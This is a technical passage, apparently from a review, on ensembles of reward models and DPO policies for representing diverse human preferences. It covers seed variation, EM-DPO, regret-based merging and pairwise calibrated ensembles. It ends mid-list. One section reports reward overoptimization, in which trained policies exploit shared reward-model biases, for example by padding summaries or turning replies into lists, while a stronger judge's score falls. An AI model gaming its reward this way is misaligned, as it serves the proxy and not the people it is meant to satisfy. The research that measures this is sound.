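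Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also explain when changing only the seed is enough to make ensemble members differ. If training always finds the same solution, as it does for a convex problem, members need different data. Neural networks have many local optima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions. Resampling the training data made their ensembles worse, probably because a standard bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

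In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from several random starts and measured how often two networks labelled the same picture differently. Networks from different starts disagreed much more than snapshots from a single run. Fort et al. also generated variants of one trained network in four ways, for example by switching off random units. The variants' predictions stayed close to the original's, even where their weights had moved a long way. Independent starts gave a better combination of accuracy and disagreement, and their advantage grew with harder problems and more powerful networks.

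These results support the idea that changing the seed can produce a really different model, but they concern tasks where each picture has a correct label. Averaging helps there because the networks make different mistakes. The fact that two classifiers mislabel different pictures is no reason to expect them to represent different groups of people.

All members of a seeded DPO ensemble inherit billions of weights from one pretrained model, so the seed affects only what happens afterwards. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, report that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss, and that this limits their diversity. Their ensembles improved when the models explored the basin more widely, but got worse when the models left it, because they lost the benefits of pretraining.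 *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) instead used models that differed in pretraining seed, subset of the pretraining data or size. When the new task had few examples, this gave better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning did.

The random seed also affects pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch, varying the starting weights, the data order or both. Varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and varying the data order helped slightly more.

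Little of that benefit can remain after fine-tuning. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares LoRA adapters trained with 15 different seeds to predict brain scans. The adapters' weight changes were almost at right angles to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.026. Each adapter contains a random matrix that training hardly alters, so two seeds use different directions whatever they learn. Yet the adapters changed the frozen model's predictions in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.93 between the changes under different seeds. The seed-specific part of a prediction had essentially no correlation with the brain data (−0.003), and ensembles that varied only the seed stopped improving at about 12 members. Adding a member with a different pretrained model still improved accuracy. Predicting brain scans is very different from modelling preferences,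 but the result is a reason not to treat distance between weights as evidence of different behaviour.

### Five pretraining seeds by five fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed of reward models separately. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined the starting weights and which part of the text collection the model was trained on. They fine-tuned each copy with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every size and task. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, the helpfulness of replies from HH-RLHF, and whether a news summary agreed with its article.

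The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still score a prompt's responses on different scales. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulled the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, which made the scores comparable across models.

On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with the labels 71.4% of the time on average for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for helpfulness and 91.3% for news summaries. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation between models was at most 1.2 percentage points.

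The models diverged when used to choose among new responses. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses and a reward model keeps the one it scores highest. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, a random summary had an average reward of 0.67. Choosing the best of 64 raised this to 2.88 when scored by the reward model that made the choice, 2.63 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 when scored by models with a different one. Rescoring with models that shared the pretraining seed therefore revealed less than half of the overestimate revealed by models that did not.

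The table shows how often two reward models chose the same response, and how often an ensemble's choice beat a response from the policy before selection. Each ensemble averaged five models' scores, and a larger reward model decided which response won.

| Result at the largest size | One reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models choose the same summary out of 64 | – | 43% | 26% |
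| Two models choose the same reply out of 32 | – | 47% | 35% |
| Win rate, Reddit summaries | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Win rate, helpful replies | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Changing the fine-tuning seed clearly had some effect, since two models that shared everything else selected different summaries more than half the time. But several of the 64 summaries may be about equally good, so selecting different ones need not mean that the models had learned different human preferences. Ensembles raised the win rate modestly when their members differed in fine-tuning seed, and more when they differed in pretraining seed. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, also judged both kinds of ensemble better than single reward models. It judged the pretraining-seed ensembles better for summaries, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds for replies.

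Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models with reinforcement learning. As training went on, the reward models' scores for the policy's responses diverged, especially under a weak KL penalty and when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. In many runs, the score from the larger reward model eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles that varied the pretraining seed.

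Some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. Only about 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data were lists, with little difference between preferred and rejected replies, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Averaging the reward models could not correct these habits, because all of the models scored them too highly. The researchers suggest that training pushes the policy towards responses far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is a problem for coverage, because members have the most room to differ on responses that the data leave open, and even there they can share a bias.

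### Other reward-model ensembles

The experiment tested a suspicion that Gleave and Irving had raised a year earlier in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). Their ensembles combined new random output layers with resampled data, in which each member weighted every comparison either 0 or 2. They hoped that disagreement between members would show which comparisons people should label next, but choosing comparisons by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

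Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from it. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and their actual error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. With 42 members, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving attributed the weak correlation to all the members starting from the same pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support that explanation, but also show that separately pretrained models still share some errors.

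Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their five reward models shared one pretrained model and the same data, and differed only in the starting values of the output layer and in data order. A larger reward model stood in for the human judge. The researchers used its labels either unchanged or with 25% flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n selection, ensembles improved the final score over the average single reward model by about 30% with unchanged labels and about 75% with partly flipped labels.

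The best rules for combining the members' rewards were cautious. One used the lowest reward any member gave a response, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement among members. Both kept the score from falling under heavy selection, while a simple average did not when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty. Different fine-tuning seeds therefore produced enough diversity to catch many errors in this setting. But a single model had produced all the labels, and the flipped labels were deliberate errors, so the setting contained only one true preference and could not show whether an ensemble recovers a minority view.

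The cautious rules may even work against people with minority preferences. Suppose two reward models each give the tactful answer 1 point, while one gives the blunt answer 3 points and the other gives it −2. Under the lowest-reward rule, the tactful answer scores 1 and the blunt answer scores −2, so the tactful answer is preferred. To cover more preferences, the ensemble would instead have to keep a response that only some members score highly available to the people who want it.

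*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reported much larger differences among ten reward models. On each of four benchmarks, the median variance of the ten scores for the same response was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across models, so the models differed by more than a constant. If the reward gaps in a DPO ensemble varied this much, some members would prefer the minority's answer even when preferences split 80–20.

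The way the ensemble was built makes that comparison doubtful. Banerjee and colleagues trained one full reward model, attached nine more output layers, froze everything below them and trained only the ten layers for half a pass through the data. At their learning rate, each weight could change by only about 0.01 to 0.02 in total, roughly the size of typical random starting values. Much of the disagreement between the layers may therefore be left over from those starting values. In their main experiment, they held the policy closer to the reference model on responses where the ten layers disagreed most. With GPT-2 as the policy, this cut the proportion of runs that ended up worse than the reference model from 29% to 5%.

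### From reward models to policies

A DPO model fits an implicit reward with the same loss as an ordinary reward model, so findings about shared data and pretrained weights should carry over to some extent. If 25 reward models can have the same accuracy and still rank new responses differently, DPO models with equal test accuracy can probably differ on new prompts too. Small differences in implicit reward also matter more in a policy. At β = 0.1, if two members' reward gaps between a pair of responses differ by 0.5, their odds of producing one response over the other differ by a factor of about 150. This can reverse the favoured answer on a close question, but not on one where the majority is far ahead.

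In other respects, reward models are a poor guide to DPO ensembles. Their new output layer starts with random weights, so different seeds give different scores from the beginning. DPO needs no such layer, and LoRA adapters initially leave the model unchanged, so every member starts with identical behaviour. Reward models also score responses written by another model, whereas a DPO model has to write its own. Two DPO models might rank a blunt answer quite differently while neither ever writes it. Most of these experiments also merged the reward models' scores to select responses or train a policy, and measured the quality of the results by a single standard. They did not test whether different members suited different people.

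### Seed variation after DPO

Liu and colleagues measured seed variation in policies trained on a known mixture of opinions. For the comparison of Democrats with Republicans, they ran their survey experiment with three seeds. The seed controlled the order of the data, the starting values of the LoRA adapters and, for GRPO, the answers the model sampled during training. The examples and settings stayed the same.

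The table shows how much the agreement score varied between seeds on questions covered by training. This score is the share of matched answers on the Democratic side. Each figure is the standard deviation across three seeds, combined over the 11 mixtures as a root mean square, in percentage points.

| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
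| SFT, DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| SFT, GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

DPO directly after SFT varied less across seeds than SFT alone on all three models. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed. Placing DPO before GRPO roughly halved GRPO's variation on Qwen and OLMo but increased it on Llama.

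The DPO formula may explain the low variation. After training on a 60–40 split, the ideal log-odds of the majority answer are 0.41 for SFT, which copies the split, and 4.05 for DPO at β = 0.1. Noise in the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1 would change the most probable answer in about a third of SFT runs, but in only about one DPO run in 40,000. The agreement score counts only the most probable answer, so it would be much steadier after DPO. The sharpening that removes the minority's answer from one model also makes a new seed unlikely to restore it.

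The path that ended with DPO after GRPO does not fit this pattern. It varied most of all on Llama and OLMo, and least on Qwen. Each seed had its own SFT and GRPO stages, so DPO started from a different reference model each time. DPO tends to preserve its reference model's lean, which may be why the variation remained. The separate SFT stages also mean that the figures for DPO directly after SFT include differences from the SFT stage. An ensemble whose members all start from one SFT model would probably vary even less.

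Three seeds give only a rough estimate of variation, and the total can stay stable while answers to individual questions change. Two models could each side with Democrats on 75 of 100 questions and still disagree on 50 of them. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* therefore also measures consistency, which is how often two models give the same prediction for the same input. Liu and colleagues do not report consistency for their seed test. If seeds changed the answers to different questions independently, a variation of 2.3 points over 100 questions would correspond to two models disagreeing on about 11% of them, and 1.2 points to about 3%.

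Identical models can seem to differ on a single question because their answers are sampled. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) accounts for this when comparing five policies trained from one 7-billion-parameter model with only the seed changed. For each problem, it randomly reassigns the recorded successes and failures among the policies, keeping the total fixed. If the original differences are no larger than those after reassignment, sampling alone could explain them.

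This effect grows with the number of members. If five identical policies each have a 50% chance of success and answer a problem 16 times, the luckiest will succeed about 10 times on average. With 28 policies, that rises to about 12. Choosing the best member for each problem after seeing the results would suggest a success rate of 75%, although every member's true rate is 50%. To show that independently seeded models serve different people, researchers would have to choose each person's member using one set of answers and test that choice on another.

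## One DPO model for each hidden type of person

In a seeded ensemble, chance determines which preferences each model learns. Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO also trains several DPO models, but it fits each one to a different group of people. It infers the groups from the choices annotators make when they compare responses, so it needs no labels such as country or party. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review that applies voting theory to machine learning, describes such methods as a move from single-winner elections to multi-winner elections or personalised systems.

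### Estimating types and retraining models

EM-DPO assumes that every annotator belongs to one of K hidden types and that annotators of the same type share a reward function. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type or how common each type is. The method also assumes that an annotator's type has no effect on which prompts they see, so the prompts alone carry no information about type.

The method trains one policy for each type, π₁ to π_K, all from the same reference model ρ. It uses expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for data with missing labels, which alternates between guessing the labels and refitting the models.

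The E-step estimates each annotator's type. Let Pₖ be the usual DPO probability of a choice, computed with type k's policy, and let αₖ be the current estimate of type k's share of the population. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

γᵢₖ = αₖ ∏ⱼ Pₖ(choice j) / Σₗ αₗ ∏ⱼ Pₗ(choice j)

Each product includes all the choices that annotator i made. Suppose there are two types with equal shares, and an annotator's three choices have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under type 1 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 under type 2. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so the annotator belongs to type 1 with probability 0.504/0.624, or about 0.81.

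The M-step retrains the models. The new share αₖ is the average of γᵢₖ over all annotators, and policy k minimises

−Σᵢ γᵢₖ Σⱼ log Pₖ(choice j of annotator i)

This is the DPO loss with a weight on each annotator. The three pairs in the example have weight 0.81 in the first model's training and 0.19 in the second's. If the only other annotator had a weight of 0.25 for type 1, the new share of type 1 would be 0.53. The next E-step uses the new shares and the retrained models, and the cycle repeats.

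Weak evidence adds up over many choices. If type 1 gives each of an annotator's 32 choices a probability of 0.6 and type 2 gives each 0.5, the annotator belongs to type 1 with probability 0.997. Chidambaram and colleagues include β in their derivation but leave it out of the algorithm as printed. Omitting a β of 0.1 would make every reward gap ten times as large and push the estimated type probabilities much closer to 0 or 1.

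### Breaking the tie between identical copies

The algorithm starts with K copies of the reference model and equal shares. The copies all give any particular choice the same probability, so the E-step assigns each annotator to every type with weight 1/K. The M-step then gives all K models the same loss. If they also train on the same batches in the same order, they remain identical however long the procedure runs.

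To break the tie, Chidambaram and colleagues start from the assignments of K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into groups around K centres. For one of their baselines, they apply K-means to the average embedding (a numerical representation of meaning) of the texts each person preferred, and they presumably do the same here. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point but do not discuss random seeds.

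A seed could also break the tie if each copy had its own data order or starting LoRA weights. Suppose one model happens to give each of an annotator's 32 choices a probability of 0.51 and the other gives each 0.49. The E-step turns this small difference into a weight of 0.78 for the first model, which then trains mostly on people like this annotator. An ordinary seeded ensemble has no such feedback. In EM-DPO, the seed might determine which model gets which type, or even which grouping the procedure reaches, but what each model learns would still come from the annotators' choices. K-means usually starts from random centres, so the seed may also have some influence in the published version.

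The feedback disappears when each annotator makes only one choice. Suppose half the population always chooses A and half always chooses B, and the two models give A probabilities of 51% and 49%. People who chose A get a weight of 0.51 for the first model, and people who chose B get 0.49. The first model's weighted data then favours A by 51 to 49, which it already predicts, so the two models never move further apart, no matter how many people take part.

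### What one choice per person cannot reveal

No other algorithm could separate the two camps from this data either, and the proof behind Chidambaram and colleagues' counterexample is short. Let the vector u describe how much a person values each feature of a response, such as its warmth or frankness, and let d be the difference between the features of two responses. With linear rewards, the person chooses the first response with probability σ(u·d). If half the population has tastes u and the other half has the opposite tastes −u, the share that chooses the first response is

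½ σ(u·d) + ½ σ(−u·d) = ½

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). An indifferent population also splits evenly on every possible pair, so even better questions cannot tell the two populations apart.

A choice among three responses can reveal that people have opposite tastes, even if each person chooses only once. Suppose three answers about the dull novel have a frankness of −1, 0 and 1, and that half the population has a taste for frankness of 2 and the other half −2. The shares choosing the three answers are 44%, 12% and 44%. If the tastes are 1 and −1, the shares are 38%, 24% and 38%, and if everyone is indifferent, each answer gets a third. The middle answer's share falls as the opposite tastes get stronger, because people with strong tastes in either direction avoid it.

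The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. It shows that one choice among three or more options from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of tastes, under four conditions:

- Rewards are linear in known features.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough, as they are in normal, uniform and exponential distributions.
- The features of the responses vary in every direction, including around zero.
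- The prompts and responses that people see do not depend on their tastes.

The last condition often fails when people write their own prompts. The theorem also does not give the number of people needed in practice, and a language model's implicit reward is not linear in a short list of known features.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit without assuming linear rewards. Anonymous two-way choices cannot reveal which response has the higher average reward across the population. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other 40% choose A 1% of the time. A wins 54.4% of the comparisons, but the average reward gap is −0.52, so B has the higher average reward. If everyone were alike, the same 54.4% would mean that A had the higher reward.

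Asking each person more questions also helps. A person's choice probabilities across enough varied pairs identify their tastes, but the number of different comparisons has to grow with the number of features, which Chidambaram and colleagues consider unrealistic for language models. Shirali and colleagues show that even two choices linked to the same person are informative. If half the population chooses A 90% of the time and half chooses it 10% of the time, a person asked twice gives the same answer with probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 for an indifferent person. Two linked choices are enough to estimate how much people disagree about a pair, but not to recover every type. Shirali and colleagues also point out that EM-DPO lacks guarantees and needs further assumptions to identify its types.

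### Merging the ensemble into one policy

An ensemble fitted to types can serve people differently only if the system can match each person to a model. The E-step formula can do this for a user who has already compared a few responses. For users with no data, Chidambaram and colleagues use a min-max regret rule to merge the type models into a single policy.

The regret of type k under a policy π is the average reward that type k gets from its own model πₖ, minus the average reward it gets from π. The reward for type k is β log(πₖ(y)/ρ(y)), so no separate reward model is needed. The merged policy should minimise the largest regret of any type, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model ρ.

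Solving this directly is expensive, because the policy has to write new responses throughout training and all K models have to score them. In their experiments, Chidambaram and colleagues use a cheaper approximation:

1. Start from the reference model and give every type the same weight λₖ.
2. Give each annotator the weight Σₖ λₖ γᵢₖ and train on a few batches with the weighted DPO loss.
3. Compute each type's regret under the new policy.
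4. Multiply the weight of each type by a factor that grows exponentially with its regret, rescale the weights and return to step 2.

A third version trains no new model and only searches for the best fixed proportions in which to mix the existing ones.

Under this rule, the policy's answers don't reflect how common each type is. Suppose 80% of people give the tactful answer A a reward of 2 and the blunt answer B zero, while the other 20% do the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that gives A with probability a leaves the first type with a regret of 2(1 − a) and the second with 2a. The larger regret is smallest at a = 0.5, so the policy answers A half the time, whether the population is split 80–20 or 99–1. With the 80–20 split, 50% of people on average get the answer they want, compared with 80% if the policy always answered A. A small type that EM inferred from careless labels would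 have as much influence as the majority.

The policy also depends on how strong each preference is. If the blunt type's reward for B were 4 instead of 2, the policy would answer B two-thirds of the time. A compromise answer can reduce the largest regret. If both types gave an answer C a reward of 1.5 in the original example, always answering C would lower the largest regret from 1 to 0.5, although neither type would get its favourite answer.

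Shirali and colleagues object to a similar rule, which maximises the reward of the worst-off type, because adding 5 to all of one type's rewards changes none of its predicted choices but can change which type counts as worst off. They prove that, under weak assumptions, only weighted averages of the types' rewards rank responses consistently. Regret is unaffected by added constants because it subtracts two rewards of the same type. It still depends on the size of the reward gaps, and in the Bradley–Terry model, people who choose more consistently have larger gaps.

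### Experiments with simulated people

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on Mistral 7B, with β = 0.1, five rounds of EM and four types. They chose four because adding more barely improved the results on validation data. In both experiments, a program simulated the annotators.

The first experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. The researchers simulated 1,500 people for training, with 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each person answered 32 questions by drawing from their country's distribution of answers, and a random alternative became the rejected response, which produced 48,000 preference pairs.

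The three points of comparison were a single DPO model; Cluster DPO, which sorts people into two groups with K-means and trains a model for each; and an ensemble trained with the true country labels. For each country, the reported result is from the ensemble member with the highest average reward margin between chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

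| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan | Average reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 1.03 |
| Cluster DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% | 1.11 |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% | 1.38 |
| DPO with true labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% | 1.11 |

EM-DPO's average margin was a third higher than the single model's, but its average accuracy was less than half a percentage point higher. Britain, the smallest group, gained most, while Indonesia and Mexico lost slightly. If each accuracy comes from the 256 evaluation examples the paper lists, its standard error is nearly three points, so none of these differences is convincing on its own.

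Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO achieved larger margins than the ensemble with true labels because it found structure within the countries. Longer training could also explain this. A model trained on the data five times will usually separate chosen from rejected responses more widely than one trained on it once, without ranking more pairs correctly. Picking the best member for each country also assumes perfect routing, and it gives a four-member ensemble more chances to do well than a two-member one.

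The second experiment tested the theory about three-way choices. It used 990 phrases from MPI, a personality test for language models, and three invented personalities. The first two had exactly opposite tastes and each made up 30% of the population, while the third made up 40%. Each simulated person made only one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows accuracy.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
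|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Cluster DPO, two-way choices | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Cluster DPO, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

As the theory predicts, three-way choices helped EM-DPO with the two opposite personalities. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three phrases rather than two, since Cluster DPO also improved by about 1.5 points on the same personalities. Even with three-way choices, EM-DPO closed only about a quarter of the gap between the single model and the ensemble with true labels, and it did worse than the single model on the third personality. EM-DPO had the larger reward margin for two of the personalities, but for the first, Cluster DPO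 with three-way choices had a margin of 0.246 against EM-DPO's 0.152.

Min-max merging reduced the largest regret in both experiments. On the survey questions it was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for the single DPO model and 3.54 for a uniform mixture of the type models. On the personality test, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The uniform mixture did worst both times, so specialised models without routing can leave the worst-served type worse off than a single DPO model does. EM-DPO had inferred four types from a population of three personalities. The regrets are calculated from the rewards implied by these inferred type models, so a model that misrepresents its people would also distort their regret.

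### Mixtures over prompts and over preference strength

Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, also combine several policies, which they call experts, but they assign preference pairs, rather than people, to the experts. They model the probability of a choice as a weighted sum of Bradley–Terry probabilities, one per expert. In Mix-DPO, the weights are the same for every prompt. In MoE-DPO (mixture-of-experts DPO), a small gating network computes them from the prompt and, optionally, information about the user.

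For each pair, the method uses the E-step formula with a single choice to calculate the probability that each expert was responsible. It therefore ignores whether two pairs came from the same person. Two-way choices then leave the mix of tastes undetermined, as they do in EM-DPO when each annotator makes one choice. A gating network that receives only the prompt can separate topics, but not two people who ask the same question. Bohne and colleagues also propose penalties that push the assignments towards certainty late in training. These penalties could make experts differ even if the data contains no evidence of distinct types.

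Their main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the first, it wrote film reviews, and the preferences came from automatic scores for sentiment, informativeness and grammar. Compared with ordinary DPO, Mix-DPO with three output layers on one shared model raised sentiment from 0.610 to 0.654 and grammar from 0.216 to 0.241, but lowered informativeness from 0.363 to 0.326. The best single expert for each score beat ordinary DPO, reaching 0.720 for sentiment, 0.267 for grammar and 0.396 for informativeness, so routing would have helped more than mixing. The average responsibilities moved only from one-third each to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, although Bohne and colleagues describe a clear separation between the experts.

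In the second experiment, MoE-DPO handled both film and book reviews. Its sentiment score rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. The two "user groups" were two topics with the same goal, positive sentiment, so the improvement does not show that the method can serve people who disagree. A poster by Bohne, Polak and colleagues, *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, describes a closer test, in which GPT-4 simulated four types of user, who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The poster reports higher win rates for MoE-DPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, but gives no figures.

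Despite its similar name, the MixDPO of Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, trains only one policy. It treats beta as a random quantity that varies from choice to choice and learns its distribution, either log-normal or Gamma, together with the policy. The loss for a pair is

−log E[σ(βΔ)]

where E is the average over beta and Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios of policy to reference model. A large beta stands for a person who distinguishes sharply between the responses, a small one for someone who is nearly indifferent.

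Beta is always positive, so everyone in this model leans towards the same answer in a given pair. Imai and colleagues state this as an assumption: people share a notion of quality and differ only in how much they care about it. The method therefore cannot represent a minority that prefers the blunt answer. It may even favour the majority more than a model with a single beta would. If beta is 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability, fitting an 80–20 split requires Δ to be 15.7, compared with 13.9 when beta is always 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, this raises the odds of the tactful answer from about 1 million:1 to 6.6 million:1.

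Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on three datasets, using GPT-4-Turbo to compare each trained model's responses with those it gave before preference training. On PRISM, which contains the choices of more than 1,500 people and many prompts about values and controversies, Pythia-2.8B's win rate was 51.1% with DPO, 59.6% with the log-normal version of MixDPO and 62.3% with the Gamma version. Llama-3.2-1B gained less than three points. On HH-RLHF, the log-normal version beat DPO by about two points with both models, but the Gamma version did worse than DPO, with win rates of 58.2% against 69.3% for Pythia and 54.9% against 71.6% for Llama. Training MixDPO took only 2 to 10% longer than DPO.

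The learned variance of beta fell quickly on HH-RLHF and stayed higher on the other two datasets. Imai and colleagues interpret this variance as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset. But the data constrains it only loosely, because the loss depends on the product of beta and Δ. If every pair contains different responses, a flexible enough policy can adjust Δ to fit any split in preferences under any distribution of beta. On PRISM, MixDPO also increased the average preference margins across age, gender, education and employment groups. One policy can do that by widening the margins between responses that most people in each group already rank the same way.

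## Ensembles whose votes match the share of people on each side

EM-DPO needs to know which choices came from the same annotator. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, set a goal that does not require this information. They aim to train an ensemble of reward functions in which, for any two responses, the share of reward functions that score one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. A developer would then train a separate policy on each reward function.

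### Counting votes

Each reward function rⱼ in the ensemble has a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. A reward function votes for whichever response it scores higher, however small the gap. The ensemble's vote share for response y₁ over y₂ is

q = Σⱼ wⱼ × [rⱼ(y₁) > rⱼ(y₂)]

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If p is the share of annotators who prefer y₁, the ensemble is pairwise calibrated when q = p for every pair. Its calibration error is the average of (q − p)² over prompts and over pairs of responses that the base model writes.

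Suppose 70% of people prefer the tactful answer A about the dull novel and 30% prefer the blunt answer B. The error on this pair is zero if 7 of 10 equally weighted reward functions score A higher, and 0.01 if 8 of 10 do. Unequal weights allow smaller ensembles. Micha's *Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example in which two people rank three responses in one order and a third person swaps the top two. Two reward functions with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 match how these three people split on every pair.

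If 80% of people prefer A and every member of the ensemble does too, then q = 1 and the error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Adding more members that prefer A doesn't reduce the error, because q stays at 1. In a seeded DPO ensemble, every member will prefer A on an 80–20 pair unless changing the seed shifts the reward gaps by far more than it can when the models are well fitted.

Squared error penalises an ensemble very little for ignoring small minorities. If every model votes with the majority, the error is 0.16 on a 60–40 pair but only 0.0025 on a 95–5 pair, so an ensemble can have a very low average error and still leave out every view that one person in twenty holds.

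The measure also ignores the size of the reward gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a single reward model with a gap of 1.39 predicts an 80–20 split, but the measure counts it as a unanimous vote for A. Halpern and colleagues argue that this choice is easier to work with, and that a policy trained with a small beta almost always follows the order of the rewards.

### Why a small ensemble can be enough

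Halpern and colleagues proved that some ensemble of k equally weighted reward functions has a calibration error of at most 1/(4k). 25 reward functions are therefore enough to keep the error to at most 0.01, however many annotators, prompts or responses there are. The theorem assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference between any two responses, and that some available reward function reproduces all of that annotator's choices without ties.

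The proof uses k annotators drawn at random and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. On a pair where a share p prefers y₁, the number of votes for y₁ follows a binomial distribution, so the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected error averaged over all pairs is therefore also at most 1/(4k), so at least one possible draw must have an average error no larger than that.

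By the same formula, the reward functions of 28 randomly chosen people have an expected error of 0.16/28, or about 0.006, on an 80–20 pair. That is a seventh of the 0.04 for 28 seeded models that all side with the majority.

Nobody observes people's complete reward functions, so the proof does not provide a way to build the ensemble. Even when there is only one prompt with m responses and every pairwise share is known exactly, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in all cases unless P = NP. Such an ensemble always exists in this case, with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members.

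In real data, a few annotators give only a rough estimate of p. With n annotators per pair, this raises the measured error by p(1 − p)/n on average. For an 80–20 pair with four annotators, even a perfect ensemble would have an average measured error of 0.04. The increase is the same for every ensemble, so minimising the measured error is still sound. In principle, this works even with one label per pair, if there are enough pairs to learn from.

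### Leaving out extreme members

A calibrated ensemble could contain a reward function that almost everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each reward function a disagreement score, the probability that it disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. Let s be the lowest score that any reward function can achieve, ε the ensemble's calibration error, and c a number of at least 2 that sets how strict the test is. An outlier is a reward function with a score above

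c × s + (c + 1)√ε

Outliers hold at most 1/(c − 1) of the ensemble's weight. Removing them, along with any other members that must be removed to ensure no outlier remains, leaves an ensemble with an error of at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))².

A reward function's average distance from the ensemble's vote shares equals its average disagreement with a randomly drawn member. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can be many times its average, so only a small part of the ensemble's weight can lie far from the reward function closest to the ensemble. Only a small part can therefore lie far from the ensemble. The ensemble's vote shares are close to the population's, so few members can be far from the population either. Removing members with a total weight of 0.1 changes any vote share by at most 0.1. The test uses only the ensemble's votes, so it needs no further human data.

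These bounds are loose. If every pair splits 80–20, s is 0.2, and a single reward function that always votes with the majority has an error of 0.04. Guaranteeing a lower error after removing outliers requires c to be above 6, but then an outlier would need a disagreement score above 1.2, which is impossible because the score is a probability. The theorem is more useful when people agree about most pairs and split evenly on a few. If 90% of pairs are unanimous and 10% split 50–50, always voting with the majority has an error of 0.025. With ε = 0.0001 and c = 11, the ensemble without outliers has an error of at most 0.012. Even then, a reward function counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with people 67% of the time.

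### Fitting each new member to the remaining error

To build ensembles in practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time:

1. Record the share p of annotators who prefer y₁ in each pair, instead of keeping only the majority's verdict.
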